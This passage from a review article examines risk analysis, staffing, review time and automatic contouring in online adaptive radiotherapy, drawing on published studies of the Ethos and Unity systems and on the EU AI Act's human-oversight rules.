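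The teams broadly agree on where the main risks are. For adapt-to-shape treatment on the Elekta Unity, *Risk analysis of the Unity 1.5T MR-Linac adapt-to-shape workflow* (2025) places 62 high-ranking failure modes in contouring and planning, steps that matter much less when staff only shift the existing plan. In a talk summarised in ESTRO's *Abstract Book PART II* (2026), from the European radiotherapy society's annual meeting, Sarah Osman of University College London Hospitals attributes the failures mainly to human factors, time pressure and the complexity of the process. The teams' agreement is some evidence, but it is weaker because they read one another's lists and many of them learned the same machine from the same manufacturer. They could also all be wrong about how often a failure happens.

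Incident reports could help settle that, but there are hardly any. Balaji and colleagues searched SAFRON and the American RO-ILS, two databases in which clinics share radiotherapy incidents. They found no relevant reports on online adaptive treatment in SAFRON and two in RO-ILS, both describing problems that the published FMEAs already covered. The small number is not evidence of safety, because adaptive treatment is still fairly new and staff can report only the errors they notice.

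### STPA and a single decision

In STPA, the team draws a diagram of who controls what and what information each person gets back after acting. A control action is something a person does to direct the system, such as approving a contour. The team then considers four ways each control action could be unsafe: the person does not take it, takes it incorrectly, takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continues it too long or stops it too soon.

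Take the oncologist's approval of the target contour on Ethos:

- She does not give it, because a colleague has called her away, and the patient's bladder fills while everyone waits.
- She approves a contour that leaves out part of the target.
- She approves it while the bladder contour that guided it still needs correcting.
- She stops checking after the middle slices, or goes on editing until the organs have moved.

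No component has failed in any of these cases. The team next considers what could cause each one. The oncologist might stop too soon because she is in a hurry, which calls for more time or more staff, or because the screen doesn't show which slices she has skipped, which calls for a change to the software. An FMEA team could arrive at the same entries, but it would have to treat them as failures of a step, and "the reviewer stopped early" is easy to leave out when the step appears complete.

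Wong and colleagues first used STPA to study decisions at the Ethos console. In *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system*, Foote, McClatchy and colleagues (2025) applied it to the whole process at Massachusetts General Hospital, where Ethos had to work with another company's patient record system. Nobody on the team had experience with adaptive treatment on Ethos when the work began.

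The team identified 119 control actions and 496 ways they could be unsafe. It judged that existing checks would catch 257 of these. It rated the detectability of another 144 as medium and the remaining 95 as low, and gave both groups priority for new safeguards.

Many of the errors in contouring the daily scan received a medium rating because an oncologist reviews the contours before the software makes the plan. Using these ratings to find out whether review works is circular, because they are based on the assumption that the oncologist has a fair chance of noticing the error. The clinic needs to know how good that chance is when a patient is waiting.

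The team also recorded 2,026 instances of 12 recurring causes. Distraction or accidental omission made up 20.1% of them, rushing or feeling rushed 17.2%, and missing or poor training 15.9%. The figure for rushing is based on the roughly 350 times the team named it as a possible cause, not on the share of errors it causes.

Delay was the most common consequence, at 26.8% of the 1,249 instances the team recorded. Haste and delay can worsen each other, since time lost at one step leaves less for the next check.

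The hospital introduced many safeguards. Staff had to qualify for adaptive work, and only physicists trained in it could check the plans. A physicist led a short team meeting before each treatment, and a second physicist reviewed every fraction afterwards. Foote and colleagues believe that these steps made staff more alert to weak points and so limited the consequences of mistakes. But the hospital was changing its procedures and the analysis at the same time, so they could not measure whether error rates fell.

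Foote and colleagues also report that in more than 600 fractions, staff had seen no unsafe action that was missing from the list. This is limited evidence that the list was complete. The analysis continued through the first year of treatment, so the team could add what it learned. The list also had 496 entries, many of them broad, so few unsafe actions could fall outside it. Even if the list had been fixed from the start, seeing no unlisted action in 600 fractions would be compatible with a true rate of about 1 in 200 fractions.

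### A year of irregularities in Würzburg

*Re-evaluation of the prospective risk analysis* (Wegener, Käthner and colleagues, 2024) tests predicted failures more strictly, by comparing them with irregularities reported at the University Hospital Würzburg. The hospital carried out an FMEA in spring 2022 while introducing Ethos, when staff had only their training and some test runs to go on, and listed 122 failure modes. Over the next year, it delivered 400 adaptive fractions. Staff used an electronic form to report every irregularity, including errors they had caught before treatment.

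There were 126 irregularities, 66 of them in adaptive treatment, and most were errors that routine checks had caught. In the largest group, 24 cases, the software proposed an inadequate target, and copying the original target across without deforming it worked better. Staff left out the second scan before treatment three times.

Many of the predicted failures happened or nearly happened, although Wegener and colleagues do not say how many. The team had not foreseen several other failures. One target barely fitted within the machine's field during planning, but no longer fitted when the patient lay slightly differently or the target had lengthened. Occasionally, the machine could not compute an adapted plan.

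A third surprise involved derived structures, which are shapes the software should recalculate in every session from that day's contours. A few accidental clicks could turn one into a fixed shape from the original plan. A reviewer who knows about this mistake can easily spot it in the plan, according to the team, but a checklist written before anyone had seen it would not have included it.

Over the year, the ranking of failure modes changed more than the list itself. Of the 20 ranked highest at the end, only seven had been in the original top 20. Eleven had moved up from lower places and two were new. The ranking changed partly because the clinic had dealt with some of the early risks, though some of the change is an artefact of the team merging entries and adopting a different scoring scale. Staff had also seen some problems more often than they expected, particularly with planning templates,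 the stored sets of goals from which the software builds a plan.

The top-ranked problem was staffing. The physician who knows the patient is unexpectedly away, and the colleague who takes over is trained on the machine but does not know the details of the contours.

The team also estimated how much further safeguards would help. For wrong edits to the target, it expected a second reviewer to lower the risk priority number from 50.8 to 48.6, and a comparison of the target with earlier fractions to lower it to 44.4. Eight people gave the original scores but only six gave the new ones, so differences this small may reflect who was scoring.

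Other clinics are more optimistic about second checks. Kornek, Lotter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops*, assume in their scoring that a second person's check misses 10% of errors. Neither team based its figure on measurements of how many errors a second person catches.

### A thousand sessions in Rochester

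In *Clinical Practice-Based Failure Modes and Root Cause Analysis*, Zheng, Cummings and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 1,000 Ethos sessions for 50 patients with pelvic cancers treated at the University of Rochester between July 2021 and January 2025, and traced the causes of the problems they found.

Nine sessions had to stop or went ahead without an adapted plan. Four ended because of large movements of rectal gas, and two because patients could not hold their bladder. In another, the software failed to register that it had finished the adapted plan, and the team used the scheduled plan.

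The remaining two ended when the software crashed because a contour extended outside the outline of the body. The crash occurred during a consistency check that the software ran only if someone had edited the contours by hand. In that early version of Ethos, correcting a contour took a few minutes and could also make the team lose the whole session. The clinic began trimming contours that crossed the body outline during planning, and the crashes stopped.

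Two of the Würzburg surprises also appear in the Rochester review. In two sessions for one patient, part of the target lay beyond the reach of the leaves that shape the beam, and the adapted plan contained spots with more than 150% of the prescribed dose. The limit was 107%. The clinic solved this by positioning the patient 1.5 cm further along the couch from the start.

The Rochester team found a second way for a derived structure to become fixed. If a planner creates it with the wrong tool, it looks correct in the original plan and has the same symbol as a correctly created one, but it does not update on the day of treatment. Staff now check a software-generated report for the words "arithmetically calculated".

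The scheduled plan, which clinics treat as a safe fallback much like conventional treatment, also caused problems. Ethos aligns it automatically by maximising the overlap of all the targets taken together. In two cases that Zheng and colleagues describe, the lymph nodes took up more space than the prostate bed (the area where the prostate was before surgery), so they had more influence on the alignment. Part of the prostate bed received too little dose in both cases, and the rectum received too much in one. In conventional treatment, therapists could have aligned the prostate bed by hand, but on Ethos they could have noticed the problem only in the dose display.

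Zheng and colleagues conclude that failures like these are hard to foresee with FMEA alone, though this is a judgement, since they did not test earlier predictions against the sessions. But the overlap with Würzburg suggests that a failure that surprises one clinic may already be familiar to another, so a new clinic can copy it onto its own list. The details still depend on the software version and local habits. At Rochester, for instance, contours come from a separate program and staff have to match them by hand on import, which can introduce errors that other clinics may not face.

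### How many incidents the predictions cover

Clinics used FMEA in radiotherapy for years before many of them checked it against actual events. Yang, Cao and colleagues (2015) wrote in *Validating FMEA output against incident learning data* that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet done so. The clearest counts come from conventional treatment, which has more patients and longer records.

Gilmore and Rowbottom compared their list with 38 incidents that staff had reported over two years. The list missed 13 of them, mostly delays or problems with appointments, and delays matter more in adaptive treatment. *Incident Learning and Failure-Mode-and-Effects-Analysis Guided Safety Initiatives in Radiation Medicine* cites another hospital whose FMEA had missed 42% of its reported incidents.

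At Erlangen in Germany, Kornek and colleagues collected 304 reports in 15 months and compared the relevant ones with 23 predicted failure modes. The predictions covered five of six events that had affected patients' care and 17 of 31 near misses. The team added 16 failure modes based on the reports.

The two teams disagree about whether the missed failures matter. Gilmore and Rowbottom found that most were minor. In Erlangen, the added failure modes had risk priority numbers similar to those of the original ones, but the team had first excluded reports with negligible effects. Including those reports would have lowered the numbers for the added modes.

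On these figures, a careful team foresees somewhat more than half of the incidents its staff later report. The proportion depends partly on how the team words each predicted failure. "Wrong contour" will match more incidents than "bladder contour stops short of the bladder wall", but it gives a reviewer less idea of what to look for.

Showing that a prediction was wrong is much harder. Staff in Erlangen never reported 12 of the 23 predicted failures. Some were probably too rare to appear in 15 months. For the rest, Kornek and colleagues could not tell whether the safeguards were working or staff were not reporting the failures. The team had enough reports to correct only one of its frequency scores. That score was for organs that were missing, wrongly labelled or wrongly drawn, which staff had reported 68 times.

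### The errors that reviewers miss

All these comparisons rely on errors that somebody noticed, so they cannot give a detection rate. Würzburg's staff recorded 24 inadequate targets, and their log would look the same whether they had missed one more (a 96% detection rate) or another 24 (50%). Rochester's figure of more than 99% of sessions delivered successfully has the same limitation, because a session with an unnoticed contour error would also count as delivered.

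A rise in error reports is equally ambiguous. After a clinic adds a second check, staff may report more errors because they catch more, because the software is making more, or because the new procedure has reminded them to file reports.

FMEA and STPA can still help a clinic decide where to direct its effort. They can reveal that a check depends on one physician being present, that a screen hides something the reviewer needs, or that nobody is responsible for confirming that a derived structure has updated. The work is manageable, although not trivial. Gilmore and Rowbottom's exercise took about 30 hours of staff time, while Würzburg's re-evaluation took about 100, plus roughly another 100 in preparation. The Würzburg results suggest that a clinic should repeat the exercise after its first year and again when the software changes.

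A clinic can measure what share of errors its reviewers catch only if it knows how many errors the plans contain. The practical way to do this is to seed plans with known errors, as researchers have done in studies of finished plans. The list from an FMEA or STPA is a good source of realistic errors, such as a bladder contour that stops short, a derived structure that no longer updates, or a plan built from last year's template.

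## Setting the time, staff and responsibility for review

Teams that analysed adaptive treatment in advance expected rushing to be a frequent cause of unsafe actions, and after a year of treatment the team at Würzburg ranked staffing as its top risk. Clinics have some control over both, because before the first patient arrives they choose how long each appointment lasts, who sits at the console and who must approve the treatment.

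### How long a session takes

When Ethos was new, clinics had to use simulations to estimate how long contouring and planning would take. In *Initial Evaluation of a Novel Cone-Beam CT-Based Semi-Automated Online Adaptive Radiotherapy System* (2020), Yoon, Lin and colleagues replayed old scans of five head and neck patients in an emulator, a practice copy of the software. Over 15 sessions, contouring and planning took a median of 19 minutes 34 seconds (range about 13 to 31 minutes). The software's computing took roughly six of those minutes.

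Yock, Ahmed and colleagues used the same method for more than 300 sessions in *Initial analysis of the dosimetric benefit and clinical resource cost* (2021). The average was 24.4 minutes for cervical cancer and 9.2 for rectal cancer. Most of the gap came from editing the target, which took 13.1 minutes for cervical cancer and 2.7 for rectal cancer. De Jong's team in Amsterdam needed about 20 minutes between scans with real rectal cancer patients. The two clinics drew their targets differently, which may explain part of the difference, but the simulation also left out patient movement and time spent waiting for colleagues.

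The first large clinical record comes from the University of Alabama at Birmingham. In *A roadmap for implementation of kV‐CBCT online adaptive radiation therapy*, Stanley, Harms and colleagues (2023) used the machine's log files to time 1,045 adaptive sessions for a mix of cancers during the clinic's first year with Ethos.

| Step | Average (min) | Standard deviation | Shortest to longest |
|---|---|---|---|
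| Positioning the patient | 9.4 | 5.9 | 1.5 to 44.3 |
| First scan and influencer contours | 4.7 | 4.4 | 1.0 to 56.5 |
| Target review and editing | 4.8 | 4.0 | 1.0 to 29.5 |
| Plan review and choice | 5.8 | 3.1 | 1.1 to 22.7 |
| Second dose calculation | 4.6 | 2.1 | 1.3 to 17.5 |
| Beam delivery | 5.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 to 58.9 |
| Whole session | 34.5 | 11.4 | 15.6 to 90.7 |

Contour review and editing took 9.5 minutes on average, including the time the software spent drawing the contours. Sessions without adaptation on the same machine averaged 16.8 minutes in total. The two longest adaptive sessions lasted about 90 minutes each because the team had to start again, once after a prostate patient urinated during planning and once after a liver patient moved.

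Suppose a clinic with these averages books 40 minutes per patient, which leaves 5.5 minutes spare in a typical session. If poor scans one day double the contour review time from 9.5 minutes to 19, each session lasts 44 minutes. The delay grows by 4 minutes with each patient, so the sixth enters the room 20 minutes late. If that patient drank water on schedule, the bladder will be fuller than planned, and the contours may need more correction than usual. The time from the start of contouring to the second scan also rises for every patient that day, from about 20 minutes to 29.

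A clinic that treats one kind of cancer can work to a tighter schedule. Malygina, Palm and Hecht (2026) timed 1,366 sessions for 69 prostate patients at Saarland University Medical Center. They measured adaptation time from the start of the daily scan to the end of contour correction, including any wait for the doctor, whom the therapists called by radio. It first averaged 16.0 minutes, partly because staff had to draw the back wall of the rectum by hand every day. The team then wrote a rule that automatically derives the back wall from the rectum contour, and the average fell to 10.5 minutes. Someone still has to check the rectum contour, since an error there now carries over to the wall.

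HyperSight imaging later reduced the whole session from 25.8 to 23.3 minutes, although the staff's growing experience probably helped. After both changes, 93% of sessions finished within 30 minutes. At six patients a day, the other 7% would mean about two overruns a week. Some patients were consistently slow, and individual averages still ranged from 20.0 to 27.7 minutes, so a clinic could use the first few sessions to decide who needs a longer slot. All of these patients were mobile and fairly fit, so a clinic with frailer patients should expect longer sessions.

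Adaptive treatment takes longer for the stomach than for the prostate. Zhong, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Cone Beam Online Adaptive Radiation Therapy*, treated ten patients with gastric lymphoma, whose planning target volumes varied from 37% smaller than planned to 91% larger. In the 93 sessions they timed, the doctor's part at the console averaged 18.9 minutes and ranged from 6.6 to 38.8. That time includes waiting for the doctor to arrive, so the review itself was shorter. Beam delivery took another 15 minutes because patients had to hold their breath, and the clinic booked an hour for each session.

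### What an extra minute costs

A longer slot gives clinicians more time to review a plan, but it also gives the organs more time to move. Khouya, Pöttgen and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptation Time as a Determinant of the Dosimetric Effectiveness*, measured this effect in nine patients with bladder cancer in Essen. The patients had full bladders, which keeps healthy bladder wall away from the high dose. Afterwards, three oncologists agreed on the target's position on a second scan, and the team calculated the dose the target would have received from the plan made for the first scan.

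The team summarised each result as an equivalent uniform dose, the even dose that would have the same biological effect as the uneven one actually delivered:

equivalent uniform dose = (average of dᵢᵃ)^(1/a), with a = −20

Here dᵢ is the dose in one small piece of the target. The large negative exponent weights cold spots heavily. If 95% of the target receives the full dose and 5% receives only 80% of it, the average is 99%, but the equivalent uniform dose is 92%.

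With a 5 mm margin, all 137 fractions exceeded 95% of the prescribed dose on the first scan. By the second scan, a median of 18.8 minutes later, a third had fallen below that level. The team estimated that only 2% would have done so after 10 minutes, assuming that the bladder filled at a steady rate between the scans.

Over a whole course, the shortfalls largely evened out. Eight of the nine patients received at least 99% of the prescribed dose. The ninth received 91.5%, but would have exceeded 99% if the team had counted only sessions where adaptation took less than 20.8 minutes.

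In five of the patients, the dose fell with time more steeply than average. They tended to have smaller bladders, with a median of 110 ml against 255 ml in the others. For these five, Khouya and colleagues modelled the chance that the dose over the whole course would fall below 95%:

log-odds = −6.47 + 0.60 × (minutes of adaptation) − 1.58 × (margin in mm)

In the formula, each extra minute adds 0.60 and each extra millimetre of margin subtracts 1.58, so offsetting one minute takes about 0.38 mm of margin and offsetting five takes 1.9 mm. At a margin of 5 mm, the predicted risk is less than 1% after 15 minutes, about 9% after 20 and about two in three after 25. Doubling the review in the earlier example would add 9.5 minutes, and these patients would need another 3.6 mm of margin to offset it.

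The slope is probably too steep for general use. It comes from five patients whom the team grouped together because their dose fell quickly. Slow sessions may also have involved awkward anatomy, where the target would have moved more anyway. When the team modelled change within each session instead of comparing sessions, the dose fell by 2.9% of the prescription per minute rather than 4.3%, though the difference was not statistically significant. Khouya and colleagues also cite an MRI study of bladder tumours by Eijkelenkamp and colleagues, in which the margin needed grew from 4.0 mm at 10 to 15 minutes to 6.4 mm at 30 to 35 minutes. That is about 0.6 mm every five minutes, a third of the Essen rate.

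The prostate also drifts. In *Optimizing Workflow for Cone Beam Computed Tomography-Based Online Adaptive Radiation Therapy*, Kalinauskaite, Künzel and colleagues (2025) studied 613 sessions with 34 prostate patients at the Charité hospital in Berlin. Each extra minute between the two scans multiplied the odds of a visible change inside the PTV by about 1.1, so ten extra minutes would multiply them by about 2.6. They do not say how often a visible change affected the dose. They also cite *Intrafraction Motion and Margin Assessment for Ethos Online Adaptive Radiotherapy Treatments* (Byrne, Teh and colleagues, 2023) for the finding that a 17-minute workflow allowed margins of 4 mm.

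Drift affects every session, but only some sessions have a serious contour error. Five more minutes of review are worthwhile if they remove a 7 mm error from the target, but when the contours were already right, they only add drift that the margin has to cover. It therefore makes more sense to lengthen review when something looks wrong than to lengthen it for everyone, and to look for time savings in the minutes when nobody is reviewing. Khouya and colleagues put the optimisation time at 3 to 4 minutes for plans with fixed beam angles and 13 to 14 for plans in which the beam sweeps around the patient, so choosing fixed beams saves about ten minutes without shortening review.

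### Who sits at the console

In the most cautious staffing model, a doctor attends every session. Doctors need little training for this because they already know how to contour. Stanley and colleagues allowed about three days, mostly for learning the software. The drawbacks are any delay before the doctor arrives and the time she spends, which was nearly 19 minutes per session in the gastric lymphoma series. Little evidence exists on how good doctors' contours are under these conditions, because most studies use them as the standard for judging everyone else's.

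Alabama had a physicist stay for the whole of every adaptive session to edit the contours, choose the plan and check the images. The doctor attended the first session and one a week after that, or every session if the patient was receiving stereotactic treatment, which delivers a few large doses. Physicists had about 11 to 12 days of training, along with contouring tests and individual review with experts in anatomy. This arrangement frees the doctor but takes an average of six hours of a physicist's day. Stanley and colleagues don't compare the physicists' contours with doctors', though an oncologist verified the target before the patient's next treatment.

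*Leveraging CT-based online adaptive radiotherapy for dose escalation in hypofractionated radiotherapy* describes a physicist-led protocol for lung cancer that leaves physicists less to decide. The software copies the target across without changing its shape, and only the attending doctor may redraw it. A doctor trained in adaptive treatment is always on site, and staff check offline any session the attending doctor did not lead.

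Therapist-led treatment has the most evidence. *Clinical implementation of RTT-only CBCT-guided online adaptive focal radiotherapy for bladder cancer* (Goudschaal, Azzarouali and colleagues, 2024) compared two groups of 14 patients in Amsterdam. The first group had a doctor and a physicist at every session, and the later group was treated by two therapists. A radiation oncologist taught the therapists to draw the target, and they practised in the emulator, passed an examination and completed ten supervised clinical sessions. For the hospital's earlier rectal protocol, de Jong and colleagues had given each therapist 40 hours of individual practice.

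The average session fell from 27.6 to 24.1 minutes, though some of that gain may come from experience, because the therapist-led group came second. The larger saving was in doctors' and physicists' time. The doctor and physicist attended each patient's first session, and the therapists called one or both of them in 46 of the remaining 266. Doctors took part in 37 of the 280 sessions, whereas previously they had attended every session. Therapists called doctors mostly about the small bowel and physicists mostly about a change in the plan's monitor units.

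An oncologist later scored the therapists' outlines of the visible tumour or tumour bed in 84 sessions, and would have left 51 unchanged, moved the edge by less than 3 mm in 22, and moved it by 3 to 6 mm in 11. Goudschaal and colleagues count all 84 as clinically acceptable because the tumour would still have been inside the PTV. That standard is lenient for the 11 larger errors, because the margin also has to allow for the bladder filling during the session, and a 5 mm contour error leaves little room for that. The oncologist may also have been more likely to agree with the contours because they were already drawn.

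Westerhoff, Raaijmakers and colleagues (2024), in *Treatment time and learning curve analysis of 1.5 T MR-Linac workflows*, analysed a much larger sample of 4,942 sessions on the Elekta Unity in Utrecht. When therapists took over from doctors, the average adaptation time for prostate cancer fell from 28 to 25 minutes. It did not change significantly for rectal cancer or for lymph nodes in the pelvis or abdomen. With practice, therapists became four to eight minutes faster at three of the four treatment sites. The improvement came after 68 sessions for pelvic lymph nodes, 139 for the prostate and 203 for the rectum, although Westerhoff and colleagues warn that these numbers depend on how many sessions the analysis includes. They found no improvement in the abdomen, perhaps because the anatomy there varies too much from patient to patient.

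Two earlier comparisons in Utrecht found that therapists' and doctors' contours were similar. Moreira, Li and colleagues reached the same conclusion in *Feasibility of Therapist‐Driven MR‐Guided Adaptive Radiotherapy for Oligometastatic Disease*, a pilot study of cancers that had spread to a few sites. They compared trained therapists' contours with oncologists' consensus contours and found no clinically significant change in dose. *Proposal and Evaluation of a Physician-Free, Real-Time On-Table Adaptive Radiotherapy (PF-ROAR) Workflow* proposes MRIdian sessions without a doctor, but only for carefully selected patients.

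A therapist-led session saves little time if a doctor then has to approve everything while the patient waits. Westerhoff and colleagues cite a study by Beckert and colleagues in which trained therapists cut contouring from 20 minutes to 8, but the doctor's review used up most of the time saved.

The Berlin team tried to shorten the doctor's review by changing what the software uses to build the target. With the bladder and rectum as influencers, doctors corrected the target in 61% of sessions. Adding the prostate lowered this to 51%. The rate fell to 11% when the team also added the seminal vesicles and, where necessary, the bowel, and had the software derive the target from these organs by fixed rules. Kalinauskaite and colleagues infer that therapists could handle the other 89% of sessions alone. Total session time did not change significantly, because therapists spent longer on the influencers.

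The 11% may partly reflect how hard it had become to change a target. In the last arrangement, doctors could no longer edit the target directly and had to go back and change an influencer. Across the study, a major correction added 5.6 minutes to contouring. Some doctors may have let small errors pass, and nobody compared the accepted targets with an independent reference. The doctors also found the 11% by looking at every target, and therapists working alone would have to recognise those cases themselves.

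Remote approval is the least studied of the four models. In 2021, de Jong and colleagues were still investigating whether a doctor or physicist could view the console screens from elsewhere. Goudschaal and colleagues trained doctors and physicists to support therapists remotely, but did not report the time or quality of remote help separately from help at the console. Remote approval would spare the doctor the walk to the machine, but it would also take her away from the patient, the therapist and any discussion in the room. A clinic would need to measure whether she catches as many errors from her office.

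### Fewer people or more reviewers

In *Safety and Efficiency Analysis of Operational Decision-Making* (2024), Wong, Byrne and colleagues argue for a small team. Working with people from four centres that staff their consoles differently, they applied STPA to the decisions people make during a session. They identified six control actions and 97 hazardous scenarios, with the most in contour editing and the fewest in patient positioning. Twelve scenarios arose from having any support staff, and another five from having them in person or remotely.

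They conclude that the safest and most efficient programme would need little or no support at the console, because every extra person adds to the coordination needed. The people already there would need more training in contouring, choosing a plan, the cognitive biases that the analysis identified, and strategies for overcoming them.

The count gives only modest support to this conclusion. Support staff figure in 17 of the 97 scenarios, so 80 would remain without them. The list also doesn't show how many errors the absent doctor would have caught. The Amsterdam results are more direct evidence that a small, well-trained team can work, at least for one cancer and with help available by phone.

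Several reviewers can catch errors that one would miss. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of target errors. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both miss only 4%. But people looking at the same scan tend to make related mistakes. If a streak in the image misleads them both, or the second reviewer assumes that the first has checked properly, the second might miss half of what the first missed, and 10% of the errors would get through.

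A second person at the same screen therefore provides weak independent review, because she sees a contour her colleague has just accepted, hears his reasons and knows that the patient is waiting. Someone who reviews the session later, alone, is more likely to see the contour afresh, but cannot stop that day's treatment. In Amsterdam, oncologists checked target coverage offline for each patient's first five sessions, and physicists checked a random selection of plans. Feedback on 6 of the 280 sessions required staff to adjust the workflow immediately, mainly because of how therapists had outlined the small bowel and which part of the target they had aligned first.

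Wong's proposal is compatible with this kind of second look, because a clinic can keep the console team small and still have someone else examine its work before the next session. How much harm an error does before that check depends on the schedule, since one bad session is 5% of a 20-session course but 20% of a five-session course. This is a good reason for Alabama's rule that a doctor must attend every stereotactic treatment.

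### Who approves what

Clinics differ in who can approve a plan. At the Charité, treatment starts only when a radiation oncologist and a medical physics expert have both approved it. In Alabama, the physicist's decision is enough on most days. In Amsterdam, therapists follow a traffic light protocol, which lists findings and whether to continue or contact the doctor or physicist for each. In Utrecht, therapists may accept a plan that misses a clinical goal if the original plan missed it too, but they must consult someone about a new violation.

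However staff divide the work, a written rule should name who approves the scan, the influencers, the target, the plan, the second dose calculation and the final position. It should also name a substitute who knows the details of the patient's contours, because approval from someone who doesn't know them may provide little assurance.

National law limits the choice of staff. Goudschaal and colleagues report that rules in the Netherlands and the UK allow therapists to run adaptive sessions by themselves. Westerhoff and colleagues note that other countries require a doctor or physicist to be present. Stanley and colleagues judged that adapting plans lay outside a therapist's traditional role, but this was their clinic's view of professional practice, not a finding about competence.

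Current radiotherapy planning software assists clinicians, who make the treatment decision. Yoon and colleagues describe Ethos, for example, as semi-automated, with every final decision on contours and treatment left to human review. Such software counts as a medical device in both the US and the EU.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

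Neither article specifies a minimum review time, a minimum number of reviewers, or which profession should do the work. A hospital could teach its therapists about automation bias and give them full authority to override the software, yet still book slots so short that they rarely use it.

These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law postponed them to December 2, 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for others. The later date should apply to medical devices, because the Act groups them with products that other EU safety laws already cover. The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists separately, such as recruitment. Until then, EU law on medical devices and each country's rules on radiotherapy continue to govern these systems.

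### The argument over full automation

If therapists can replace doctors at the console, software might eventually replace the therapists' review. Callens, Malone and colleagues (2024), in *Is full-automation in radiotherapy treatment planning ready for take off?*, draw on aviation to consider this possibility, because aviation has decades of experience with automatic systems and the people who supervise them. Their paper, which came out of a 2023 ESTRO workshop, sets out levels of automation in radiotherapy and what people would still do at each level.

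Callens and colleagues warn of complacency, overreliance and attention tunnelling, in which a person concentrates on one display and misses the rest. They also list data overload, poor transparency and inadequate training. They suggest giving people and software complementary roles, using checklists, setting safety requirements for how the two interact, and automating routine work so that staff can think. They conclude that human judgement remains irreplaceable, particularly in complex cases, and call for more research on human factors and more learning from incidents.

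The best counterargument is that unreviewed adaptation may still be better than no adaptation. In the simulation by Yoon and colleagues, plans based on uncorrected contours met the limits for healthy organs more often than the original plans did. A clinic without enough staff for proper review might reasonably ask whether its patients would be better off with the software alone. But the simulation covered only five patients, and software that helps on average can still put the target in the wrong place in an occasional session, which is mainly what review is meant to catch.

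Research since 2024 has answered part of what Callens and colleagues asked. Software can now compute a plan in less than a second for simple prostate cases, so planning speed is no longer the obstacle in those cases. The hospital analyses from Boston and Würzburg have added to what clinics know about their own errors, and experiments in pathology and intensive care have measured how people respond to bad advice. Nobody has yet made the most relevant comparison, which would mean putting the same known errors into reviewed and unreviewed adaptive plans and measuring the dose patients would have received.

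Better software could also make the reviewer's task harder by giving her less practice at spotting errors. A therapist who handles 30 sessions a week, with 11% of targets needing correction, sees about three faulty targets a week. If the rate fell to 1%, she would see one about every three weeks, after roughly a hundred correct ones. Clinics could keep her in practice with faulty cases in the emulator, where no patient is waiting.

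## Reviewing the machine's contours

Staff with a few minutes at the console cannot check every slice of every contour with equal care. Several teams have left automatic contours unedited and calculated the effect on the dose, and their results help show where careful checking matters most. Two recent experiments suggest that clinicians who do correct a machine's contour often stop well short of the true edge.

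### Where to look first

Clinicians review the influencers first, because the software uses them to place the target. They then review the target, followed by any organ at risk close to it.

In the pelvis, target errors tend to cluster at the ends of structures. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Prospects for daily online adaptive radiotherapy for cervical cancer*, reran 265 Ethos sessions from ten patients in Beijing in the emulator without edits. They compared the automatic contours with the physicians' corrected versions and found that about 92% had needed minor edits or none. They measured the remaining disagreement with the 95% Hausdorff distance, which is the largest gap between two outlines after the most extreme 5% of gaps are excluded. It averaged 10.5 mm for the uterus, 7.3 mm for the upper half of the vaginal target and 4.6 mm for the lower half. For the lymph nodes, it was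 about 5 mm in the lowest regions and 2 to 4 mm in those higher up.

The prostate shows a similar pattern. In *Evaluation of daily online contour adaptation by radiation therapists for prostate cancer*, two observers checked contours that therapists had drawn on an MRI-guided machine. Most of their changes were at the top and bottom of the gland and affected one to three slices. A hurried reviewer may therefore do better to check the end slices of the target first, because the contour is usually right in the middle ones.

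Schmidt, Bajerski and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility of automated AI-based contouring and stable radiomic feature assessment*, compared manual, automatic and edited contours for 50 prostate patients on HyperSight scans and planning CTs. They measured agreement with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the volume two contours share divided by the sum of their volumes, so identical contours score 1. The median was 0.95 to 0.96 for the bladder and thigh bones, but only 0.76 to 0.83 for the seminal vesicles and penile bulb. Part of this gap comes from size, since a 2 mm error affects a larger share of a small organ. The Hausdorff distances differed less, at 3.0 to 3.4 mm for the small structures and 1.9 to 2.2 mm for the large ones.

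For organs at risk, a contour error's distance from the target matters more than the contour's overall accuracy. Magallon-Baro, Milder and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Using Unedited CT-Based DIR-Propagated Autocontours on Online ART*, studied pancreatic cancer, where the stomach, duodenum and bowel lie next to the target. They compared automatic and manual contours over the whole organ and within 3, 1 and 0.5 cm of the PTV, because the dose falls off quickly outside the PTV.

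### What unedited contours do to the dose

Moazzezi, Rose and colleagues (2021), in *Prospects for daily online adaptive radiotherapy via ethos for prostate cancer patients*, replanned ten sessions for each of 25 patients without editing the machine's contours. A physicist and a physician then corrected the contours, and the team calculated the dose the corrected target would have received from those plans. Of the 250 sessions, 96% needed some correction, but 70% of the target corrections changed less than a tenth of the volume. Most of them removed seminal vesicle from a target that was too large, an error that irradiates extra tissue but does not miss the tumour.

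In 24 of the patients, the edits made little difference. The team measured how often at least 98% of the target received more than 95% of the prescribed dose. The original plan achieved this in 89% of sessions and the unedited adapted plan in 97%. The team estimated that editing first would have raised the figure to 100%. Correcting the bladder and rectum changed the share of each organ in the high-dose region by an average of 0.3 percentage points.

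In the 25th patient, the top of the prostate bulged into the bladder, and the software left that part out in all ten sessions. The automatic target was 31% too small on average, and adapting the plan gave the prostate a lower dose than the original plan would have. The error was visible on the scan. It would not have averaged out over the course of treatment, because it recurred in every session.

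Zhang and colleagues found that edits made a small average difference in cervical cancer too, and that the difference depended on the margin. The uterus had the largest contour errors, but 99.4% of it received the full dose without edits, probably because the team had given it a 10 mm margin. In patients who had had surgery, the vaginal target had smaller errors but only a 5 mm margin, and 97.1% of it received the full dose without edits and almost 100% with them. Editing lengthened the average adaptation from about 8 minutes to 14.5 in these patients, and from 8.5 to 18 in those who still had a uterus.

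Mao and colleagues studied 290 sessions with ten lung cancer patients. According to *Review of cone beam computed tomography based online adaptive radiotherapy*, adapting with unedited contours improved target coverage, and editing the contours improved it further.

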